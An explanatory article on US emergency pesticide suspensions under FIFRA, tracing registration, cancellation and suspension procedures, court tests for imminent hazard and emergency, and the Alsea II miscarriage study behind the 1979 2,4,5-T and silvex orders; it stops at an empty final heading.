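# Emergency pesticide suspensions under US law, from 2,4,5-T to dinoseb

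## How US law licenses pesticides and takes them off the market

An emergency suspension is an order from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that bans a pesticide immediately, before the manufacturer has had any notice or hearing. The ban is temporary and lasts while the agency decides, through a much slower process, whether to end the pesticide's licence permanently. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which governs the sale and use of pesticides in the United States, formally gives this power to the head of the agency, the Administrator.

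EPA has used the power rarely. Six orders are certain:

- 28 February 1979: the herbicide 2,4,5-T
- 28 February 1979: silvex, a chemically similar herbicide
- September 1983: the fumigant ethylene dibromide
- February 1984: ethylene dibromide again, for further uses
- 7 October 1986: the herbicide dinoseb
- August 2024: the herbicide DCPA, also known as Dacthal

EPA announced the last of these as its first such action in almost 40 years.

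EPA probably issued a seventh order, earlier than the other six. In a footnote to *Pactra Industries, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit wrote that EPA published a notice on 26 April 1974 of the emergency suspension of pesticide sprays containing vinyl chloride, for use in homes, hospitals, food-handling establishments and enclosed areas. Vinyl chloride was a common aerosol propellant, and earlier that year B. F. Goodrich had reported that three of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer after about nineteen years of exposure. However, when Dow Chemical challenged the 1979 orders, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979) that EPA was using its emergency power for the first time.

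The footnote cites both the old pesticide law and its 1972 replacement, so it is unclear which one EPA relied on. The wording suggests the new one, because the old law had no separate emergency suspension; every suspension took effect at once. The U.S. Congress created the emergency kind in the 1972 Act, under the heading "Emergency order". The Michigan court was therefore most likely mistaken about when emergency suspension was first used. It also wrote that no court had reviewed an emergency suspension before, which may well be right and might explain why it overlooked the 1974 order.

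### A licence for each product

With limited exceptions, nobody may sell or distribute a pesticide in the United States unless EPA has registered it. In its DCPA order (Federal Register, 2024), EPA describes a registration as a licence to sell a product for specified uses, subject to specified instructions and precautions. Those terms go on the label, which binds buyers as well as sellers, since using a pesticide against its label violates FIFRA (U.S. Department of Justice brief in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Love*, 1989). EPA can also restrict a product to certified applicators.

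EPA licenses, or registers, each pesticide product separately, so one chemical can have many registrations. About 300 registered products contained dinoseb in 1986. DCPA was down to three by 2024, all belonging to one company. *Environmental Protection Agency Efforts To Remove Hazardous Pesticides* (1973), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, put the total for all pesticides at about 32,000 in mid-1972. A single registration can cover several uses, and EPA can remove one of them, such as spraying pasture, and leave the rest.

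The company that holds a pesticide's registration is the registrant, and the farmers, foresters and others who apply the product without holding a registration are its users. A user may depend on a pesticide far more than the company that makes it, but only the company can keep it on the market. As the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in its brief in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly* (1990), a registration allows the company to sell the pesticide but does not require it to. Under the law at the time, a registration also lapsed every five years unless the registrant, or someone with the registrant's agreement, asked EPA to continue it.

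### Risks against benefits, and who has to prove the case

To register a pesticide, an applicant must show that, when used as directed, it "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Congress defined such effects as any unreasonable risk to people or the environment, taking into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. In practice, a pesticide fails if its risks outweigh its benefits.

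That is a balance, and it has no fixed threshold of safety. A fairly dangerous chemical can pass if growers badly need it and have nothing else. A milder one can fail if a safer product does the same job. The result can differ from crop to crop, since the benefit depends on the alternatives. In 2024, for instance, EPA rated the benefits of DCPA as high for growers of bok choy and kale, who had few other herbicides to put down before the weeds came up, and low for growers of dry bulb onions, who could switch. The purpose of a use matters too. Writing about the law before its 1972 revision, the D.C. Circuit, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), said that a pesticide's value in controlling disease should weigh more heavily than its value in protecting a commercial crop. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, and it decided much of the early pesticide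 law.)

FIFRA also specifies some of the benefits EPA must weigh when it moves to cancel a registration. According to the statutory text that the U.S. Department of Justice set out for the Supreme Court, the Administrator must consider how cancellation would affect the production and prices of farm commodities, retail food prices and the agricultural economy generally. Before any final cancellation, the Administrator must also consider restricting the pesticide's uses instead.

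Anyone who wants to register a pesticide or keep it registered bears the burden of proof. Until 1964, the Secretary of Agriculture, who then ran the system, had to register even products that failed the statutory requirements. These products were registered "under protest" and stayed on the market, and the Secretary's remedy was to report the violation to a federal prosecutor. Congress replaced protest registration with the present cancellation process in 1964. The D.C. Circuit concluded from the legislative history that Congress intended any substantial question about safety to trigger that process, in which the manufacturer would have to prove the product safe.

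In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA must first make a prima facie showing of hazard, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. The registrant then carries the ultimate burden of establishing safety. The same court had already put the burden on the registrant in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), when it upheld the suspension of two other insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. So if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end of a hearing, the pesticide should lose its registration.

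This burden of proof is severe on paper, but it only settles who loses when the evidence is unclear. The product normally stays on sale while the evidence is being gathered and disputed, and a registrant can be late in supplying it. In 2013, EPA told the maker of DCPA to supply a study of the chemical's effects on the thyroid by January 2016. The finished study arrived in August 2022, a few months after the agency had begun a separate proceeding to suspend a registration over the missing data.

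### Cancellation, step by step

Cancellation permanently ends a registration. To start it, the Administrator sends the registrants a notice of intent to cancel, stating the reasons and their factual basis, and makes the notice public. The Administrator can do this whenever it appears that a pesticide, when used in widespread and commonly recognised practice, generally causes unreasonable adverse effects. The notice may offer an alternative to cancellation, such as deleting some uses or rewriting the label.

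The cancellation then takes effect 30 days after the registrant receives the notice or the notice is published, whichever is later. The registrant can prevent this by making the corrections within that time, where correction is possible. Anyone adversely affected by the notice can also prevent it by requesting a hearing within the same period. This includes users, though their position is much weaker in suspensions.

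The hearing resembles a trial, with an administrative law judge (an agency official who hears cases) presiding and the parties challenging one another's evidence. If no material fact is in dispute, the judge can issue an "accelerated decision" without hearing evidence. In both cases, the judge sends the decision and the record to the Administrator, who issues the final order based on that record.

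The Administrator is the final judge of a cancellation, and so has to stay out of the dispute between the agency's staff and the registrant. But FIFRA also lets the Administrator suspend the pesticide during that dispute, which means weighing the evidence of hazard early. Russell Train, then Administrator, dealt with this conflict by delegating the power to issue suspension orders to a deputy, John Quarles (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). That practice may be why the name of another deputy, Barbara Blum, comes before that of the Administrator, Douglas Costle, in the title of the 1979 lawsuit.

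People can lawfully go on selling and using a pesticide while its cancellation is being contested, and the process takes a long time. EPA assumed that a contested hearing would take 18 months for dinoseb in 1986 and at least 18 months for DCPA in 2024. The dinoseb cancellation took twenty months, from 7 October 1986 to 10 June 1988, even though EPA never had to hold a full evidentiary hearing. Most of the 300 or so registrations lapsed after the 30 days because nobody asked for a hearing. Six registrants did ask, for fewer than 40 products, but four of them withdrew and the last two settled.

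### Why Congress rewrote the law in 1972

One of the main complaints about the older version of FIFRA, which dated from 1947, was that cancellation took too long. A registrant facing cancellation could first ask for a review by a scientific advisory committee, whose members EPA chose from nominees of the National Academy of Sciences. If the review went against the registrant, it could then ask for a public hearing, and the registration stayed in effect until both were finished.

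The Senate Commerce Committee collected the results in a 1972 report, from which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later quoted:

| Pesticide | Time the process had taken |
|---|---|
| DDT | fifteen months |
| Amitrol | two and a half years |
| Mercury algicide | fourteen months |
| Mirex | thirteen months |
| 2,4,5-T (certain uses) | unfinished after two years |

The figure for DDT slightly understates how long the agency took. By the committee's own dates, the agency issued the notice on 15 January 1971 and the Administrator signed the final order on 2 June 1972, about sixteen and a half months later. The committee accepted that a proper review was necessary but called such delays "needless". President Nixon had already complained, in February 1971, that the law's procedures were "inordinately cumbersome and time consuming".

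GAO found that, as of October 1972, some appeals had been running for as long as two and a half years. Many of the delays came from choosing committee members and preparing for hearings, more than from the review itself. GAO also found that companies appealing the cancellation of DDT, aldrin and dieldrin generally wanted to save particular uses. Because the labels stayed unchanged during the appeal, the companies could keep marketing the products for every use listed, including those nobody was defending.

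The new Act became law on 21 October 1972. It extended federal control from pesticides that crossed state lines to all pesticides, and from labeling to how people used the products. It also let EPA order people to stop selling or using products that broke the law.

It probably did not make cancellation any quicker, though Congress wanted it to. EPA issued its cancellation notice for aldrin and dieldrin in March 1971, and the proceeding was still going more than three years later, when the Environmental Law Reporter wrote about it. EPA has since assumed that a contested hearing takes 18 months. That is longer than three of the four completed delays on the Senate committee's list, and the committee was presumably picking bad cases. The comparison is rough because the 18 months is a planning assumption.

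The Act made a clearer difference to what EPA can do in the meantime. Under the old law, a suspension stopped interstate shipments from the day of the notice, and the registrant could contest it afterwards. Since 1972, an ordinary suspension has had to wait for a fast hearing if a registrant asks for one, and EPA can act first only in emergencies. Although the reform owed much to impatience, it made interim bans slower to impose in ordinary cases. It also allowed them to cover use as well as shipment.

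### Product already in the barn

*7 USC 136d*, the section of FIFRA on cancellation and suspension, lets the Administrator allow people to keep selling and using existing stocks of a pesticide after its registration ends or is suspended. Existing stocks are product that companies have already made or sold. The Administrator may attach whatever conditions seem consistent with the purposes of the law.

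According to GAO, EPA had no authority to order a pesticide recall before 1972, and the new Act did not give it any. It could only ask manufacturers to recall their products, and did not always do so. EPA argued that recalling some pesticides would be more dangerous than letting people use them up as the label directed. The manufacturers, scientists, state officials and environmental groups that GAO consulted generally disagreed. They thought that returning the stocks, with proper handling, was no more hazardous than distributing them had been. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension of heptachlor and chlordane but told EPA to reconsider its decision to let people finish their stocks, because the Administrator had not looked into retrieving them for controlled disposal.

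EPA's rules for existing stocks have varied considerably since. The dinoseb settlements let users finish stocks that had existed on the day of the emergency order, under protective conditions. With DCPA, the agency banned all use immediately and let people ship the product only to return it to the registrant. Existing stocks were a large part of why EPA issued the DCPA order at all. The company told EPA in April 2024 that it had stopped selling its one remaining product for farm use, but growers still had some, and the agency did not know how much. Separately, the 1972 Act authorised payments to anyone who owned a suspended pesticide at the time of the suspension.

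## The two kinds of suspension and the tests for each

Cancellation can take a year and a half, and the pesticide normally stays on the market meanwhile. Section 6(c) of FIFRA lets the Administrator take it off the market sooner. Two of the section's four paragraphs cover ordinary suspension, one covers emergency suspension and one covers court review.

Either kind of suspension order can ban sale and use of a pesticide until the cancellation case ends. The main difference is whether the registrant gets a hearing before the ban or after it. Because the hearing takes months, the public stays exposed to the pesticide during that time in an ordinary suspension, whereas in an emergency suspension the registrant can't sell it and users can't use it.

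### Ordinary suspension, step by step

The Administrator first notifies the registrant. The notice must include findings on whether an imminent hazard exists, so EPA must already have reached a provisional view and written down its reasons. EPA must also issue a notice of intent to cancel, before or with this notice, because an ordinary suspension lasts only until a cancellation decision.

The registrant then has five days to request an expedited hearing. If it does not request one, the Administrator may issue the suspension order, which then takes effect, and under the U.S. Code no court may review it. A company that wants to challenge an ordinary suspension must therefore do so within the agency first.

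The hearing must start within five days of the registrant's request, unless the two sides agree on a later date. *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), sets out the procedure. EPA wrote these rules in 1973 and last amended them in 1992. The agency appoints a presiding officer, who need not be an administrative law judge, and the only issue is whether an imminent hazard exists. As in a cancellation, EPA's staff present their case first and the registrant bears the ultimate burden. Growers and others whom the notice harms can ask to join, and the presiding officer may admit them if their evidence would substantially help to settle the question.

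Once the evidence is in, the timetable is tight:

| Days after the evidence closes | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 | The parties propose findings |
| 8 | The presiding officer shows them a draft recommendation |
| 10 | The presiding officer submits the recommendation |
| 12 | The parties file objections |
| 17 | The agency issues its final order |

That leaves about five days to consider objections to testimony that may span months. The presiding officer can only recommend a decision. FIFRA gives the final decision to the Administrator, and the current rules delegate it to the Environmental Appeals Board, a tribunal inside EPA.

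The fixed steps add up to 27 days: five to request a hearing, five to start it, ten for the recommendation and seven for the order. The current rules don't limit the time for taking evidence, so that stage largely determines how long an ordinary suspension takes, and the product can stay on sale throughout the process.

### Emergency suspension, and what changed in 1996

If the Administrator determines that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing, the suspension order takes effect immediately, without waiting for one. The registrant may learn of the order only afterwards and can then request the same expedited hearing, but the order stays in force during the hearing.

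That hearing is still only about imminent hazard. The agency does not hear argument on whether there was an emergency, so a registrant that thinks EPA had plenty of time has to say so in federal district court, which FIFRA allows it to do immediately. The court decides whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, and whether EPA followed the required procedure. It can stay the order but cannot rewrite it, and filing the lawsuit does not by itself lift the ban.

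| | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Imminent hazard | Imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a prior hearing |
| Notice to the registrant | Before the order | May come after the order |
| Cancellation notice | Before the order or with it | Can follow within 90 days |
| Start of the ban | After the hearing, or once the registrant has let the five days pass | Immediately |
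| Product during the hearing | Can stay on sale | Off the market |
| People taking part | Registrant, EPA and others with useful evidence | Registrant and EPA; others may only file briefs |
| If no hearing takes place | No court may review the order | The order can last until cancellation ends |
| Court review | Appeals court, after the hearing | District court, at once |

An emergency order can last much longer than the hearing it was meant to pre-empt. The Ninth Circuit's *Love v. Thomas* (1988), a case that farmers and food processors in the Pacific Northwest brought over dinoseb, established that if no hearing takes place, the emergency order remains in effect until the cancellation case ends or a court stays the order. EPA had assumed that a suspension hearing on dinoseb would take about four months. Four registrants asked for one and, according to the Department of Justice, withdrew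 their requests within two weeks. The order could then stand throughout the cancellation case, which EPA had assumed would take about 18 months.

The 90-day rule in the table comes from the *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. Before then, EPA could not issue either kind of suspension order unless it had already issued a cancellation notice or did so at the same time, according to the U.S. Code's *Editorial Notes*. The Act dropped that condition for emergencies. EPA may now suspend first, but the order expires if no cancellation notice follows within 90 days.

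The old condition could have delayed emergency orders, because a cancellation notice takes time to prepare. Since 1975, EPA has had to send the Secretary of Agriculture a copy at least 60 days in advance, with an analysis of the effects on the farm economy. It also has to consult a scientific advisory panel. The Administrator may skip both steps to prevent an imminent hazard to human health, but the exemption does not mention wildlife. If a pesticide had been killing birds in 1985, EPA would probably have had to complete both steps before it could issue an emergency order, unless the Secretary agreed to a shorter timetable. Ninety days is long enough to complete them after the order, which may be why Congress chose that figure.

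EPA first relied on the change in its 2024 DCPA order in the Federal Register, where it said it intended to issue the cancellation notice within 90 days.

### What counts as an imminent hazard

Under FIFRA, an imminent hazard exists when continued use of a pesticide during the time cancellation takes would be likely to have unreasonable adverse effects, or would pose an unreasonable hazard to the survival of an endangered species. "Imminent" therefore covers a much longer period than in ordinary speech.

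The courts' version of the test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972). The Environmental Defense Fund, a non-profit, had asked EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin. EPA started to cancel them in March 1971 but refused to suspend them in the meantime, and the group sued. The judges warned against limiting imminent hazard to "a concept of crisis". They wrote that a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" during "the year or two" that the administrative process would realistically take was enough. They sent the case back to EPA, mainly because the agency had promised to weigh benefits against harm but then discussed only harm.

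That decision came five months before the 1972 Act. The same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied the test under the new law in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), after EPA had reversed its position and suspended both chemicals.

The court's wording is stricter than the statute's because it requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm. Under the statute alone, a pesticide whose risks slightly exceeded its benefits over 18 months would seem to qualify for suspension. EPA accepts the court's requirement, and wrote in the DCPA order that the harm must be more likely, more immediate and more severe for suspension than for cancellation.

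The wording also cannot be taken quite literally about when the harm must occur. A cancer caused by pesticide residues in food may not appear for decades, so EPA could hardly ever suspend a carcinogen if the harm itself had to occur within a year or two. In its 1971 reasons for the aldrin and dieldrin decision, the agency said it could declare an imminent hazard at any point in a chain of events that might end in harm, without waiting for the final injury. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit likewise accepted a suspension based on cancers with long latency periods. The illness can therefore appear after the cancellation case ends, as long as the exposure happens during it.

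The standard of evidence is also fairly easy for EPA to meet. The court called suspension a preliminary assessment of evidence and probabilities. A court can uphold the order if "respectable scientific authority" supports the Administrator, even if other respectable scientists disagree.

### Heptachlor and chlordane, 1975

The suspension of heptachlor and chlordane shows the ordinary procedure at full length. Farmers used these insecticides mainly on corn, and householders used chlordane on lawns and gardens. Velsicol Chemical Corporation was the only US manufacturer. The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) gives the dates:

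- 18 November 1974: EPA issues a notice of intent to cancel.
- 29 July 1975: EPA issues a notice of intent to suspend most uses.
- 4 August: Velsicol requests an expedited hearing.
- 12 August: the hearing begins.
- 4 December: the record closes.
- 12 December: the judge recommends against suspension.
- 24 December: the Administrator rejects the recommendation and suspends most uses.

The agency had announced the July notice in a press release, EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975). The title was premature because, according to text further down in the release, manufacture would stop almost immediately only if no company requested a hearing. Velsicol requested one, and the order took another 148 days.

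EPA estimated that more than 38 million pounds of the two chemicals would enter the environment during the 18 months it expected cancellation to take. At an even rate, about 10 million pounds would have entered between the suspension notice and the order. The actual amount was probably lower, since farmers treated corn fields before planting and these months ran from late summer to Christmas. The 18-month estimate also looks optimistic, since the cancellation hearings had still not begun when the parties filed their briefs in the appeal.

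The notice may still have had some effect before the order. When the Administrator finally suspended the two chemicals, the exemption for existing stocks covered only products formulated before 29 July, the date of the notice. A company that kept producing during the hearing therefore risked being left with goods it could not sell. (Corn was an exception, since the Administrator let production for that use continue until August 1976.)

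The judge, Herbert Perlman, had found an imminent hazard in the aldrin and dieldrin case a year earlier, in a 109-page decision that the Environmental Law Reporter described in *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974). In this case he was "hesitantly unwilling at this time to find" that the chemicals were conclusively carcinogens in laboratory animals, but he acknowledged that the Administrator could reach the opposite conclusion on the same record.

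The Administrator did, adopting the judge's factual findings but holding that the judge had applied the wrong legal standard by requiring conclusive proof when a probable showing was enough. He also thought the evidence did show that the chemicals caused cancer in animals. That evidence consisted of five studies in mice and one in rats, none of them negative. Surveys had also found residues of the chemicals in the body fat of more than 90 per cent of the US population.

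Velsicol and the Secretary of Agriculture, Earl Butz, challenged the order in court. They argued that EPA should have to prove the hazard because suspension was such a drastic step. The D.C. Circuit left the burden of proof on the registrant, reasoning that the public faces the same risks during suspension and cancellation cases.

The Administrator suspended only some uses. Farmers treated only about 3.5 per cent of US corn acreage with the two chemicals, largely as a precaution against cutworms, and EPA found that they could inspect their fields and treat the infested ones instead. The Administrator suspended uses for which nobody had offered evidence of any benefit. Pineapples, strawberries, Florida citrus and several other uses stayed legal because he found that their benefits outweighed the risks for the limited time involved. The court accepted this but noted that EPA would have to examine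 the economics and the alternatives more closely before keeping those uses at the cancellation stage.

### What counts as an emergency

FIFRA does not define "emergency". When Dow challenged the 1979 orders against 2,4,5-T and silvex, Judge James Harvey found no definition in the legislative history, the regulations or earlier cases either.

EPA had proposed defining an emergency as a threat so immediate that continued use would probably have unreasonable adverse effects during a suspension hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called this definition "substantially valid" but revised it to match the D.C. Circuit's test for imminent hazard. Under the court's definition, an emergency exists if there is a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the "three or four months" that a suspension hearing realistically takes. The imminent hazard test is the same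 except for the period it covers.

Harvey listed five factors for EPA's decision:

1. how serious the threatened harm is
2. how immediate it is
3. how probable it is
4. how much the public would benefit from continued use during the suspension process
5. what information the Administrator had when making the decision, and how much of it

Harvey did not weight the factors, though he wanted courts to apply them with the aim of avoiding delay. The fifth factor reflects his view that a suspension hearing serves only to gather information. He based this view on a 1972 Senate committee statement that EPA could suspend without a hearing, or after one "if more information needs to be gathered". As further support, he pointed out that the Administrator had overruled the judge on heptachlor and chlordane.

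A hearing still seems useful even if it does not bind the Administrator. It can let a company cross-examine EPA's witnesses, and it produces a record that an appeals court can check. Congress evidently valued such a record. According to a Senate report that the Ninth Circuit cited, the bill sent challenges to emergency orders to district courts because, without a hearing, an appeals court would have no factual record to review.

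EPA has since applied the five factors beyond emergencies. In the DCPA order, it used them to organise its findings on imminent hazard and described the emergency decision as "even more preliminary".

Shortening the period does not necessarily change the balance of risks and benefits. Suppose a pesticide does 3 units of harm and 2 units of good every month. Over an 18-month cancellation, it does 54 units of harm and 36 of good. Over a four-month hearing, it does 12 and 8, so the ratio is the same. The emergency test is therefore harder to meet for a pesticide in steady use mainly because the harm in those few months must be serious by itself. If a pesticide is used only for a short season, the balance can depend on whether that season falls within the hearing period.

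### A pesticide with a spraying season

In a hypothetical case, farmers spray a pesticide only in months 6 to 8 after EPA sends its notices, and the spraying is likely to cause serious harm that outweighs the benefits.

| Month | At EPA | In the fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | EPA sends the suspension and cancellation notices | No spraying |
| 0 to 4 | Suspension hearing, ending in a final order | No spraying |
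| 6 to 8 | Cancellation case continues | Spraying season |
| 18 | Cancellation case ends | No spraying |

There is an imminent hazard because the spraying season falls within the 18 months of the cancellation case, but there is no emergency because nobody sprays during the four months of the hearing. EPA can hear the registrant first and still have a ban in place two months before the season. Banning the pesticide in month 0 would prevent no additional exposure and would deny the registrant a prior hearing.

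If the season ran from month 2 to month 4 instead, most or all of the harm would come before the final order, and EPA would have a good case for acting first.

EPA issued the dinoseb emergency order in October 1986, but growers of several crops in the Pacific Northwest would not spray until the following March or April. A four-month hearing could have finished by then. The Ninth Circuit held that the order was arbitrary as it applied to those growers, partly because EPA had not used the winter to hold a hearing or study their crops.

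The example also exposes a gap in Harvey's definition, which ignores who is at fault for the shortage of time. Suppose EPA knows about the hazard in month 0 but does nothing until month 5. A four-month hearing would then end in month 9, after the spraying, so EPA's own delay would have created an emergency. Ignoring fault makes sense because the people near the fields would be in the same danger either way. But an agency can then gain the power to skip a hearing by starting late.

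### How far the comparison with a restraining order goes

Harvey based his definition on the orders that courts use to stop harmful conduct. A temporary restraining order lasts until a judge can hold a proper hearing, a preliminary injunction lasts until the end of the trial, and a permanent injunction follows the trial. He matched these, in order, with emergency suspension, ordinary suspension and cancellation. The D.C. Circuit had already compared suspension with a contested preliminary injunction in 1972, when it said that suspension was not ordinarily a decision to make "in a matter of moments, or even hours or days".

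Comparing an emergency suspension to a restraining order is useful for deciding which harm counts, because both prevent harm that would occur before the next hearing. The comparison is much less useful for understanding how the suspension power is controlled.

The biggest difference is that a party that wants a restraining order has to persuade a judge, whereas EPA both alleges the emergency and issues the order. This probably changed the outcome in 1979. Harvey refused to stay the orders "with great reluctance" and said he would not have issued them himself on the information EPA had, so EPA presumably would not have got a restraining order from him if it had needed one.

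An emergency suspension also lasts far longer than a restraining order issued without notice. Under the federal court rules of the time, such a restraining order expired after ten days (now fourteen) unless the judge extended it, normally for no more than another ten. The parties expected the 1979 suspensions to last three and a half to four months before a final order. Court review was quick by ordinary standards, but it still took longer than a restraining order would normally last. Dow and the other plaintiffs sued on 6 March, six days after the suspension orders. Harvey refused an immediate stay the next day, heard four days of testimony in April and ruled on 12 April, by which time the ban had lasted six weeks.

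EPA posts no security when it suspends a pesticide, whereas a private party that obtains a restraining order usually has to post security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. This objection is weaker than it looks because the federal court rules exempt the government from posting security anyway.

EPA's defenders can reply that Congress had good reasons to give the agency more freedom than an ordinary litigant. The evidence is technical, EPA has the experts, and a registrant's licence depends on its product continuing to meet the statutory standard. These are reasonable arguments for a stronger power, but anyone who makes them concedes that an emergency suspension is much more powerful than a restraining order. It therefore may not come with the safeguards that make restraining orders tolerable.

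### Whether slow hearings enlarge the emergency power

Under Harvey's definition, whether an emergency exists depends partly on how long a suspension hearing would take, and EPA has considerable control over that. The agency could therefore widen its emergency power by running hearings inefficiently, because the longer a hearing takes, the more harm would occur during it and the easier it is to justify acting without one.

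The two suspensions of the 1970s show how much the length can vary:

| | Aldrin and dieldrin, 1974 | Heptachlor and chlordane, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to suspend | 2 August | 29 July |
| Hearing | 14 August to 12 September | 12 August to 4 December |
| Recommendation | 20 September | 12 December |
| Final order | 1 October | 24 December |
| Notice to order | 60 days | 148 days |

If the only dangerous spraying took place in the third month, there would be an emergency at the 1975 pace but not at the 1974 pace, even though the pesticide and the danger would be identical.

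EPA could not expect every suspension hearing to go as fast as the one in 1974. Perlman had already been hearing the cancellation case on aldrin and dieldrin for a year, and the suspension hearing dealt only with the risk of cancer in people.

The best reply to the objection is that people are exposed for as long as the hearing lasts, whatever the reason. If it will take four months, an estimate of two would leave out two months of harm that will occur unless EPA acts first. The definition also refers to a realistic projection, which gives a court some room to reject an inflated estimate. And EPA does not control the pace alone. In an ordinary suspension, the registrant can prolong the process by calling more witnesses or agreeing to a later start, and it gains from delay because its product stays on sale.

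This reply justifies using the actual length of the hearing in each case, but it gives EPA no reason to shorten hearings. Once an emergency order is in force, EPA already has the ban it wanted, so delay hurts the registrant instead.

A firm time limit would deal with much of the problem. EPA's 1975 regulations set one of 40 hearing days, which the Administrator could extend by ten. With hearings every weekday, that is eight to ten weeks, or about three months including the 27 days of fixed steps. The heptachlor and chlordane hearing still stayed open for more than sixteen weeks, presumably because sessions were not held every day. A limit in calendar days would be harder to stretch. The current rules have neither kind of limit, so the main check is a court's willingness to question EPA's estimate. In 1979 Harvey had little reason to question it, because Dow and the other plaintiffs had given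 him much the same figure.

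## The evidence behind the 1979 suspension of 2,4,5-T and silvex

By 1979 Americans had been using the weedkiller 2,4,5-T for about 30 years. Foresters sprayed it from helicopters to control alder and other broadleaf plants that compete with young conifers, and others used it to clear brush from pastures, roadsides and the land under power lines. It was also half of Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Manufacturing 2,4,5-T or silvex always produced traces of TCDD, a dioxin and one of the most poisonous substances known.

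EPA had known for years that TCDD harmed the unborn young of laboratory animals. It acted without a hearing in 1979 because of a study of miscarriages in Oregon that it had received a few weeks earlier. Most of the dispute that followed was about whether that study was good enough to justify an immediate ban.

### Two earlier attempts

The first restrictions followed tests at Bionetics Research Laboratories, in which mice and rats that swallowed large doses of 2,4,5-T early in pregnancy had more deformed young than expected. In April 1970 the government suspended aquatic uses and liquid products for the home. A month later it moved to cancel granular home products and all uses on food crops. Two manufacturers, Dow and Hercules, appealed to save the use on rice.

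According to Wendy Wagner (1986), in *Environmental Regulation and the Doctrine of Scientific Uncertainty*, the laboratory's sample contained about 31 parts per million of TCDD, compared with 0.1 in Dow's product, so the contaminant might have caused all the damage seen in the tests. A government institute repeated the work with a much cleaner sample and still found birth defects in rats. Hercules objected, but reviewers then found that its scientists had misplaced a decimal point and fed their rats a tenth of the intended dose.

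In July 1973 EPA announced a hearing on every registered use of 2,4,5-T. It called off the hearing in June 1974 because it could not yet measure TCDD well enough to tell whether it was building up in people and their food, and a reliable answer might be two or more years away. *2,4,5-T Hearings* (1975), a notice in a journal for tree-care professionals, told readers they could assume the federal dispute was over unless new research showed an imminent hazard.

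EPA reopened the matter in April 1978 with a formal review of the chemical's long-term risks and benefits. Walstad and Dost, who worked at Oregon State University and thought the herbicides safe, pointed out in *The Health Risks of Herbicides in Forestry* (1984) that EPA did not then think current use posed an imminent or emergency threat. EPA declared an emergency ten months after the review began.

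### Nine women and ten reviewers

In the summer of 1978, nine women from around Alsea, in the forests of Oregon's coastal range, complained to EPA that herbicide spraying had made them miscarry. Wendy Wagner instead counts eight women, who had 13 miscarriages between 1972 and 1977, all in the four to six weeks after spring spraying nearby.

EPA's first investigation, Alsea I, began that July. Agency staff gave each woman a questionnaire and sent the answers, with other information, to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists. All ten concluded that the material did not show that spraying had caused the miscarriages.

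About 15 per cent of recognised pregnancies end in miscarriage anyway, according to Hatch and Kline (1981), in *Spontaneous Abortion and Exposure During Pregnancy to the Herbicide 2,4,5-T*, so a group of women who came forward because they already suspected the spray cannot show whether miscarriages were more common than usual. EPA decided in October that it needed a broader study, and it turned to researchers at Colorado State University.

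### Alsea II

EPA issued the results of the new study as *Report of Assessment of a Field Investigation of Six-Year Spontaneous Abortion Rates* (1979), usually called Alsea II. The researchers compared three areas: a forested study area around the Alsea basin, where foresters commonly used 2,4,5-T; a control area on Oregon's eastern border; and a nearby urban area where nobody sprayed 2,4,5-T.

The researchers used records from seven hospitals to count women admitted between 1972 and 1977 for miscarriages before the twentieth week of pregnancy. For each area and month, they divided that number by the number of live births to get an index. An area with 8 such admissions and 100 live births, for example, would have an index of 0.08. They calculated the index for all six years together and for each half of the period.

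They also plotted when and how heavily foresters had sprayed. Foresters sprayed mostly from March to May, with a smaller peak in July and August, and applied about three quarters of the six-year total in the last three years. But these records covered only the Alsea basin, about 25 per cent of the study area. Hatch and Kline noted that the researchers assumed the pattern was similar in the rest.

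The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised their conclusions:

1. The study area had a significantly higher index than either of the other areas.
2. The index rose and fell in all three areas in a cycle of about four months, with an outstanding peak in June in the study area.
3. The index in the study area was significantly correlated with the amount of spraying in the Alsea basin two or three months earlier.

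The researchers thought that their separate analyses of the two three-year periods strengthened these results, but they warned that their analysis was correlational and that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation".

The results themselves gave good reasons for that caution. The index had a four-month cycle even where nobody sprayed, so something other than 2,4,5-T presumably caused at least part of the cycle. The two spraying peaks were also roughly four months apart, and two series that both peak about every four months will always line up at some delay of less than four months. The researchers had set out to test whether miscarriages were associated with the timing of spraying, but the hypotheses the court listed do not specify a delay in advance. A delay of two or three months is also longer than the four to six weeks the women had reported.

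Another weakness was that Alsea II covered the same place and years as the complaints that prompted it, so its data would have included any of the women's miscarriages that led to a hospital admission. To that extent, the researchers tested the suspicion on the same events that had raised it.

### A contaminant with no known safe dose

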